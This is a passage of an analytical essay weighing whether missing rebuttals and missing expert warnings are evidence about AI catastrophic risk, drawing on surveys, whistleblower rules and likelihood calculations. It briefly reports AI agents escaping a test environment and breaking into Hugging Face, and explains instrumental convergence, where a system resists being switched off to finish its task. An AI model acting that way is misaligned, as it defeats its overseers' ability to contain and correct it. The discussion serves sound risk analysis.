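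Neither man states the first argument, which is a reconstruction of what people seem to mean when they ask why nobody has refuted the case for AI risk. The second is also partly a reconstruction, though the writer Ramez Naam came near it in 2015. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes him as saying that Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates had all expressed concern about AI but were not AI researchers, and asking what researchers thought. Slate Star Codex complained that he then quoted the same few sceptics as every other article, such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun. A sceptic's statement that the risk is small is testimony, not silence, and a few such statements don't show what the researchers who said nothing believe.

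### Whether critics have been silent

Critics have published many objections. Garfinkel himself objected that in the usual scenario a system suddenly becomes far more capable than any other before it receives a goal, whereas machine learning developers supply a goal or feedback first and the system becomes more capable under it. He also pointed out that trained systems already learn behaviour too subtle for anyone to specify, such as recognising faces, so it isn't clear why they would fail to learn human preferences. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, argued in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that advanced systems may not pursue goals in the dangerous sense, and that small differences between their values and ours may not be disastrous. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes that AI could rapidly improve itself, partly because research tends to get harder once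 people have made the easy discoveries. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through society over decades, as earlier technologies did, which would leave time for ordinary safeguards.

A defender of the first argument can reply that none of these criticisms is *sound*. But premise 4 then becomes the defender's judgment of what the critics wrote, rather than a claim that they were silent. Lange's first condition was that a document exists and does not mention the event. Historians who disagree about everything else can check that by reading the document, whereas readers may never agree on whether Narayanan and Kapoor have refuted anything.

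Machine learning experts may not even agree on what would count as a rebuttal. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni surveyed other AI researchers and argued that the results refuted Bostrom. He said that Bostrom's main data on when human-level AI would arrive came from such surveys. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* replied that Etzioni had not addressed the reason for the impact of Bostrom's book. Someone counting published rebuttals would need a view about Bostrom's argument to decide whether to include Etzioni's.

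When a reader reports that an AI risk argument has no good rebuttal, the value of that report as evidence depends on how well the reader can recognise one. Someone who recognises only half of the good rebuttals provides much weaker evidence when he finds none. People who already accept the argument are the most likely to miss a good reply to it, so their report that none exists should count for less than the same report from a sceptic.

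Some signs are easier to check. Anyone can look for a point-by-point reply to a particular book, as Garfinkel did, although finding none supports a weaker conclusion than finding no sound objection of any kind. Garfinkel also suggested watching whether a community stays equally worried while its reasons for worrying change. That could be a sign of motivated reasoning, or it could mean that critics had found real flaws in the earlier arguments and defenders had dropped them without saying so.

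### Whether experts have failed to warn

Many experts have given warnings, contrary to the second argument's premise. In 2023 many prominent AI scientists signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, an AI company, and accused the leading companies of gambling with humanity's future. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that his former colleague Evan Hubinger, whose job is to make AI systems act in line with human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that the AI researcher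 Paul Christiano then said he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control in the very near term.

The premise could instead be that *most* experts have given no warning. That may well be true, but surveys show what many experts say when asked. The research group AI Impacts published the fourth round of its survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues, and analysed answers from 1,580 of them. Across three versions of the question, 1,489 people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their average estimate was 18.2%, and 51% of them gave at least 10%.

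That 51% is about 760 people, most of whom have presumably never issued a public warning. Before the survey, they would have looked just like researchers who thought the risk negligible. A sceptic who took their silence as evidence against the risk would have been wrong about what they believed.

The survey has weaknesses. Only about 10% of those invited replied, and worried researchers may have been more willing to take part. Portfolio adds that the sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less in the venues from which the survey drew its names. The answers also varied widely. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that a quarter of the estimates were at or below 1% and another quarter at or above 25%, and takes this to mean that the field can't agree on anything. Still, the survey asked researchers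 directly, so we don't have to guess the views of those who answered from their silence elsewhere.

Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. The silence of the other 97% does not show that they dismiss the risk, because a person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% may still worry more about disinformation. If 51% of researchers put the risk at 10% or more, and one in seventeen of those named it as their main concern, the study would find 3%.

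### Meeting an argument and studying it

A chronicler who has heard about a battle can record it, but an expert who has heard an argument must also study it closely enough to find its flaw. Garfinkel thought that many AI researchers, perhaps most, who come across summaries of these concerns "bounce off them" or find them implausible. These researchers have met some version of the argument but stop before examining it.

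The first argument requires only one expert to find the flaw, so it can hold even if many experts don't know the AI risk arguments well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 20,000 machine learning researchers, about as many as AI Impacts invited, and that 40% have met a certain AI risk argument. If 2% of those have studied it closely, there are 160 careful readers. If the argument has a decisive flaw and each careful reader has a 2% chance of spotting it, the chance that at least one does is about 96%. If only 0.2% of those who met the argument studied it closely, there are 16 careful readers and the chance falls to about 28%. Suppose also that anyone who found the flaw would have published it and that we would have recognised it. The likelihood ratio of silence, comparing no decisive flaw with a decisive flaw, is then about 25 with 160 careful readers and about 1.4 with 16.

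These figures assume that the careful readers are independent, which they probably are not. A researcher who finds the argument silly after two pages has little reason to read two hundred more, so those who keep reading are disproportionately people who found it plausible from the start. They may share an assumption that hides the flaw. If there is a 50% chance that a common cause like this would keep them all silent, the ratio for 160 careful readers drops from 25 to about 1.9.

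Widespread ignorance weakens the second argument more directly, because people who use it usually point to how many experts have said nothing. If four in five of those experts have never thought about the question, ten thousand silent researchers include only two thousand informed ones, and nobody can tell which they are. A researcher can notice a danger in the systems he builds without reading the AI safety literature, but only if he has considered the question.

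### Field's survey of what experts know

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on the first step. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading conference, and 111 responded. They rated their familiarity with four concepts from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The table shows the share who had never heard of each concept or had only heard of it. It leaves out two basic machine learning concepts that nearly everyone knew.

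| Concept | Rough meaning | All experts | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight | Keeping control of systems more capable than people | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals whatever their main goal | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Having AI pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 80% |
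| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields | A way to model the probabilities of many linked variables | 41% | 44% |

Instrumental convergence matters most here because many AI risk arguments rely on it. The usual example of a convergent subgoal is self-preservation. A system with almost any task has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it could not then finish the task. An expert who has never come across instrumental convergence can hardly have found a flaw in an argument that relies on it.

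In the results, 21% of the experts knew the concept of instrumental convergence well or fairly well. The abstract and the discussion section wrongly say that just 21% "had heard of" it. Another 16% or so must have known a little about it, and some of the remaining 63% had heard the name.

The sample probably makes experts look better informed than they are. Field accepts that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond. He also invited safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship programme in which he did the work, and they made up most of the safety researchers in the sample. The share of machine learning researchers in general who were unfamiliar with the concept was therefore probably higher than 63%, but nine in ten of those invited did not answer, so the size of the difference is unknown.

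On the other hand, people can know an argument without knowing its name. In the same survey, 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. That is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, and some of the people who agreed must have been unfamiliar with the term. Similarly, nearly everyone who trains a model tries to reduce its average error on the training data, yet 43% said they had at most heard of the term for this, empirical risk minimisation. Conversely, a person can know what instrumental convergence means without being able to say how it leads to a catastrophe.

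Field also found that the more familiar people were with instrumental convergence, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are "generally overstated" (correlation −0.23). In his conclusion, he calls the link between unfamiliarity and lower concern strong, but a correlation of that size accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. He suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

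A handful of people could have produced most of that correlation. About 9% of the sample were AI safety researchers, and on average they strongly rejected the claim that the risks are overstated. Their average ratings for all nine statements are multiples of one-seventh, so there were probably only seven of them in that comparison. If those seven knew the term well and most other respondents didn't, I estimate roughly that the gap between the two groups alone would produce a correlation of about −0.2. The correlation among academics alone would be better evidence of what happens when an ordinary researcher learns about the subject.

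The causation could run the other way, because people who find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it. As part of his survey, Field ran an experiment in which he randomly assigned participants one of four short readings. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *Wired* article that did not mention the danger. Participants became slightly more concerned after reading, but the data were too weak to show that the texts had an effect. If scepticism came mainly from unfamiliarity with the arguments, reading one should have made a visible difference. This is only mild evidence against his explanation, since just 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each text, and reading a short passage is not the same as careful study.

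### What experts say when someone asks

An interviewer can make sure that an expert has met an argument by presenting it. According to Field, Vael Gates did this in 2022, presenting standard arguments for existential risk from AI to around 100 AI experts in structured interviews and asking what they thought. Field used the language model Claude to extract the main objections from 42 of the transcripts, then turned the most common into statements for his own survey. These statements include the claims that human-level AI is too far away to worry about, that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and that people can always turn an AI off if it misbehaves.

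So experts, no doubt including many who have never published on the subject, do have objections when someone asks. Some of Field's respondents also raised objections. One complained that the reading extrapolated naively from a graph, and another wrote that current language models have no motivations or objectives. Premise 2 of the first argument therefore looks doubtful even before we consider why experts might not publish.

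But these were mostly quick reactions, which are better evidence that the experts had now met an argument than that they had studied it. For example, writers on AI risk usually reply to the claim that people can always turn an AI off by saying that a capable system would have a reason to stop them. That reply may be wrong, but an expert who had studied the argument would say why. In Field's survey, 41% of those who knew little about scalable oversight thought we can always turn AIs off, compared with 15% of those who knew the concept fairly well or better.

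AI Impacts also presented part of an argument to far more researchers. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. In one question, they summarised the argument for an "intelligence explosion", which is that once AI does nearly all research and development, it will speed up its own improvement, and within five years technological progress could become more than ten times faster. They then asked how likely this argument was to be broadly correct. The median answer was an even chance, as it had been in 2022.

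These answers are better evidence than silence. A researcher who knew of a decisive flaw in the argument would have called it unlikely, so at least half of those who answered seem not to have known of one, or not to have been confident in it. The argument may still have a flaw, since they may never have looked for one. The argument is also only one part of some AI risk arguments. Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting.

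Other answers in the same survey suggest that many respondents had not thought the subject through. Those asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance by 2047. Those asked the same about every *occupation* gave a 50% chance only by 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close. In the survey that AI Impacts published in 2026, the dates were 2042 and 2098, still 56 years apart. Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, and the two questions came with different instructions. But people with a worked-out view of how AI will develop would probably not give dates half a century apart because of the wording.

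Newer surveys also mostly measure opinion. Cybernews, a technology news site, surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, while 8% found it not at all plausible. A person can answer such a question without reading any argument for the risk, so the results do not replace Field's figures on familiarity.

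Those figures are probably out of date on the first step, because Field ran his survey before the warnings of September 2026 made headlines. Few machine learning researchers can still be unaware that some of their colleagues fear a catastrophe. But a headline gives the conclusion without the reasoning, so a researcher who has read dozens of them may never have examined the premises.

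## Would machine learning experts be expected to publish a rebuttal?

Anyone who argues from missing rebuttals assumes that an expert who examined the premises and found a decisive flaw would tell people about it. This assumption is the mention condition. Karnofsky once assumed that such an expert would not tell people.

Only one expert needs to publish a flaw for it to become known, even if most who see it stay silent. If each expert who finds a flaw has a 10% chance of publishing it (an invented figure) and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 10% with one expert, about 65% with ten, and about 96% with thirty. Flaws that are easy to see should therefore reach print, unless everyone who sees them stays silent for the same reason.

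### Reasons to publish

Newspapers and legislators now discuss AI risk regularly, so a sound rebuttal would bring its author plenty of attention, and an unsound one can too. This reward makes a good reply more likely to appear, but it also produces bad replies, which make the good one harder to find.

Some companies would profit from a rebuttal. In July 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Pauses are expensive, so a company that could prove that more capable systems will stay under human control would have a strong financial reason to publish the proof.

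Critics of the companies reply that talk of dangerous AI also advertises how powerful their products are. As in Young and colleagues' model, a company's silence is not evidence either way if nobody knows which answer it would like the public to believe. Many university researchers have the simpler motive of wanting to clear their field of the charge that it endangers humanity, and they don't need a company's permission to try.

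### Reasons not to bother

Academic machine learning mostly rewards new methods and measured results, and a reply to an argument about the future offers neither. This probably makes experts less likely to publish a rebuttal, but that is a judgment about how the field works, and no data on unwritten papers support it. The reward for such replies has also grown, because in 2024 the ICML conference began inviting position papers, which argue for a view, and NeurIPS did the same in 2025.

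There is better evidence that experts don't spend time on arguments they find implausible. In Field's survey, 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, and 42% agreed that human-level AI is too far away to be worth worrying about. If the shares are similar among AI researchers generally, thousands of them doubt the case for AI risk, and very few have published a detailed reply.

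Most of these doubters have probably not found a decisive flaw. In the same survey, 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with that and also that the risks are overstated. People who think a risk is real but exaggerated have less to publish than people who think they have refuted the argument for it.

The style of the arguments also matters. Field reports that Vael Gates found in interviews that machine learning researchers prefer technical material by other machine learning researchers to philosophical material. They are unlikely to answer arguments they don't care to read.

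An expert might also think a flaw too obvious to state, which would be a common cause of silence. But it is hard to believe that this explains silence about the current arguments, because interviewers have asked experts for their objections and writers on AI risk have collected them. If the decisive flaw is obvious, somebody has already stated it, and the readers who report finding no good rebuttal have failed to recognise that objection as decisive.

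### Confidentiality and the law

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. In a passage that Willison (2024) quotes, she wrote that even acknowledging the agreement existed broke it. People who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents (Pixel Envy, *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). Within a week the company released most former employees from the promise, except where it was mutual (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses*, 2024).

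A promise not to criticise OpenAI would hardly stop anyone from rebutting an AI risk argument, since a rebuttal doesn't criticise OpenAI and might please it. The promise discourages warnings from people who know the company's systems well, so it makes the lack of warnings weaker evidence of safety. It has almost no effect on what the lack of rebuttals shows.

Confidentiality can still block a rebuttal that depends on private data. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that much of the data needed to judge whether AI could rapidly speed up its own development exists only inside the companies. An employee who knew from unpublished experiments that AI couldn't do this would need permission to explain why.

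The clause did not silence everyone. Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). In *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, former staff state whether the clause binds them. One who had signed recalls thinking that OpenAI couldn't possibly mean to sue people for saying true and reasonable things. A former employee's later silence is more informative if he has said that no clause binds him, because a clause then can't explain it.

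Kokotajlo was also among thirteen current and former employees who published an open letter in June 2024. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports their complaint that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* notes how few details they gave. Historians rarely have a silent source's own statement that something is keeping it silent, which makes the letter unusually useful evidence.

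Sayidali and colleagues explain that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help the thirteen because those laws protect people who report lawbreaking, and the risks the thirteen feared weren't illegal. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, covers some dangers that break no law. According to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1*, a developer of the most powerful models may not use a contract to stop a covered employee from reporting a substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or retaliate against an employee who reports one.

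California's SB 53 protects only whistleblowers whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it leaves out contractors, according to Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. A catastrophic risk must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliating, though the employee can also sue. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for much of the law's narrowness. A federal bill would also cover former employees and contractors, but it was still pending in November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

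Where a protected report goes matters even more for an argument from silence. The California statute lists the state's Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company as recipients, but not journalists or the public. An employee could therefore give a fully protected warning that the public never hears about.

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, whom it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* reports both the company's statement that they had mishandled sensitive information and Congressman Greg Casar's view that they looked like whistleblowers. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, sees the dismissals as a warning against self-policing, though he works with AI whistleblowers and is not neutral. Constantin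 (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers there. Outsiders can't judge the case, because OpenAI has not identified the information or the organisation. But whichever account is true, the dismissals give the researchers' colleagues a reason to say less.

### Who has spoken in 2025 and 2026

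Many experts have spoken publicly anyway. In October 2025 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published a statement demanding a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that leading researchers signed each of the major statements on AI, but not always the same ones. A researcher who didn't sign a statement may therefore have objected only to its particular demand.

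On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and a later count was 1,324 (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary, but they did not ask for a pause.

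According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories see a real risk that AI's capabilities will advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it, and they think every company is under pressure not to slow down alone. Comments from some of them show that a signature is weak evidence of the signer's views. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he would rather have a plan than panic in a crisis.

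The list also gives a rough measure of how reluctant people are to be named. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub copy of the list made on the day of publication, contains 1,134 entries, of which 267 are anonymous. Nearly a quarter of the people on it therefore withheld their names from a mildly worded request. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Zvi) reproduces a statement in which OpenAI supported the request's aim. An employee making a harsher claim without the company's support would presumably be more reluctant to be named.

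Mild wording can also hide strong opinions. Jacob Coxon's name is on the July list, with nothing to distinguish it from the others, but he gave a far stronger warning when he resigned that September.

That same month, Chan and colleagues published their paper on the "intelligence explosion" that AI Impacts had asked researchers about. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. They argue that better AI systems would act as a larger and faster research workforce, which would build still better systems. They think people could lose control of AI as a result and, in the extreme case, go extinct.

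Much depends on what Chan and colleagues call $r$, the returns to research effort. It compares how fast AI's improvement would enlarge the automated workforce with how fast new discoveries get harder to make. Progress speeds up if $r$ is above 1 and slows over time if it is below 1. They cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. They calculate that if $r$ stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half.

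The argument is now more specific, which should make a rebuttal more likely. But Chan and colleagues have stated several of the best objections themselves. They list four frictions that could prevent an explosion: diminishing returns, shortages of computing power or data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes, such as training runs, that take a long time. They also call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. Critics have less reason to publish objections that an argument's defenders have already acknowledged, and someone who searches only for rebuttals will miss those objections.

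Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is the best-known critic. According to Field, LeCun puts the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at effectively zero. He has argued for years that language models will not reach human-level intelligence, and that engineers can design later systems to pursue only the objectives people give them, within built-in limits. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, also doubts that language models can reach general intelligence, but he signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

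The doubt LeCun and Marcus share counts against forecasts that present methods will soon produce dangerous AI. If they are right, the danger is further off, but a more capable system built some other way might still be unsafe. LeCun's proposal about objectives and limits addresses that possibility. Its success depends on whether anyone can specify limits that hold in a system more capable than its designers, and much of the dispute between the two sides is about that question.

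### Why silence in 2014 meant less

If Karnofsky's friends were right, many machine learning researchers had not encountered the arguments in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* when it appeared in 2014. Few reporters were asking for their opinion, and no major conference had a place for papers that offered only arguments. A critic who had found a decisive flaw would have had few readers. Hardly any rebuttals would have appeared that year whether or not the book was sound, so the likelihood ratio of silence was close to 1.

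Experts have had twelve years since 2014 to reply to Bostrom's argument, and they now have much more reason to. If the argument had a flaw that an able researcher could find in a few weeks, somebody would probably have published it by now. A reader who has followed the debate and found no such reply therefore has better evidence than a reader in 2014 that the argument has no such flaw. But the silence is also less complete now, because the attention that gave experts more reason to reply led some critics to do so.

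Experts have had twelve years to answer the oldest of these arguments, but much less time to answer the newer ones. Chan and colleagues rely on measurements of AI research that were not available to Bostrom, so a reply to his book might not address their paper. Showing that $r$ is below 1 would take data and months of work, so the lack of a refutation in the first weeks is no evidence that the paper is right.

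### The calculation

McGrew's three probabilities for chroniclers have close counterparts for an AI risk argument with a decisive flaw: the probability that an expert has found the flaw, the probability that someone who found it has published it, and the probability that we would have come across the publication and recognised that it was right. Let $p$ be the product of the three.

As McGrew did, start from even odds and treat silence as certain if there is no flaw. Silence here means that we know of no rebuttal we judge sound. With $c$ again as the chance of a common cause that would keep everyone silent about a flaw, the probability that there is no decisive flaw works out as

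$$P(\text{no decisive flaw} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{1}{2-(1-c)\,p}$$

All the inputs in the table are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them.

| Situation | Flaw found | Published | Recognised | Probability of no decisive flaw, no common cause | The same, with c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few experts have looked, and few would write | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Many have looked, and publication is likely | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
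| Every step is nearly certain | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.70 |

The top row seems about right for 2014, when silence barely shifted the odds. The middle row is a reasonable guess for an old and famous argument in 2026. The bottom row requires readers to recognise a sound rebuttal 95% of the time. That is hard to believe when experts can't agree on whether the existing rebuttals are sound.

A common cause, such as an assumption that all the careful readers share, matters most in the bottom row. With $c$ at 0.3, the probability that there is no decisive flaw is at most 77%, even if all three steps are otherwise certain.

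The even starting odds are also generous. Most ambitious arguments about the future contain serious mistakes, and a reader might reasonably start out 80% sure that this one has a decisive flaw. The middle row, without a common cause, has a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, which would raise the reader's confidence that there is no such flaw from 20% to only about 31%.

### An argument without a flaw can have a false conclusion

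A reader could accept everything in Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), including its probabilities, and still think the kind of catastrophe it describes unlikely. Carlsmith, a philosopher, divided the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, one of which is that people will be able to build the relevant kind of system by then. He gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true: 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%. These multiply to about 5%, though he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

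The conclusion of a flawed argument can still be true for some other reason. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a particular argument has no decisive flaw and 5% if it has one. If the argument is as likely to have such a flaw as not, the chance of catastrophe is 12.5%. Silence as informative as in the middle row, again assuming no common cause, raises it to about 15%.

A premise can also be false without anyone being able to show it yet. Researchers improve AI software by running experiments, which use computing power. If these experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest models grow, the limited data available suggest that software advances alone couldn't cause an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether the experiments do need more. The argument might fail here, and experts might be unable to publish a refutation even if all of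 them had examined it. Their silence would show only that they can't demonstrate a flaw with the evidence they have.

### The same test for missing warnings

For the silence of a single company employee, the three steps are that he would notice a serious risk, warn the public about it, and be heard by us. Suppose the first has a probability of 0.8 and the third 0.9. If a clause like OpenAI's cuts his chance of speaking publicly to 0.2, his silence raises the probability that there is no serious risk only from 50% to 54%. If he were free to speak and had a 0.7 chance of doing so, that probability would rise to 67%. These figures are invented as well, but they show how much dropping a clause can strengthen the same silence as evidence.

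The silences of a company's former employees may not be independent evidence, because one contract can silence all of them. Experts without such an employer, like tenured professors, would be a better comparison. Several of the most eminent, including Hinton and Bengio, have warned about AI risk.

Experts have warned us, so the question is how much their warnings should change our estimate of the risk. McGrew's simplification doesn't suit this question, because some experts would raise the alarm even if there were no serious risk. If public warnings from eminent experts had a 0.95 chance of appearing when the risk was serious and a 0.6 chance when it wasn't, they would be about 1.6 times as likely with a serious risk as without one. Someone who had put the chance of a serious risk at 10% would then raise it to about 15%. This calculation counts only the fact that eminent experts have warned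 us, and the reasons they give may deserve more weight or less.
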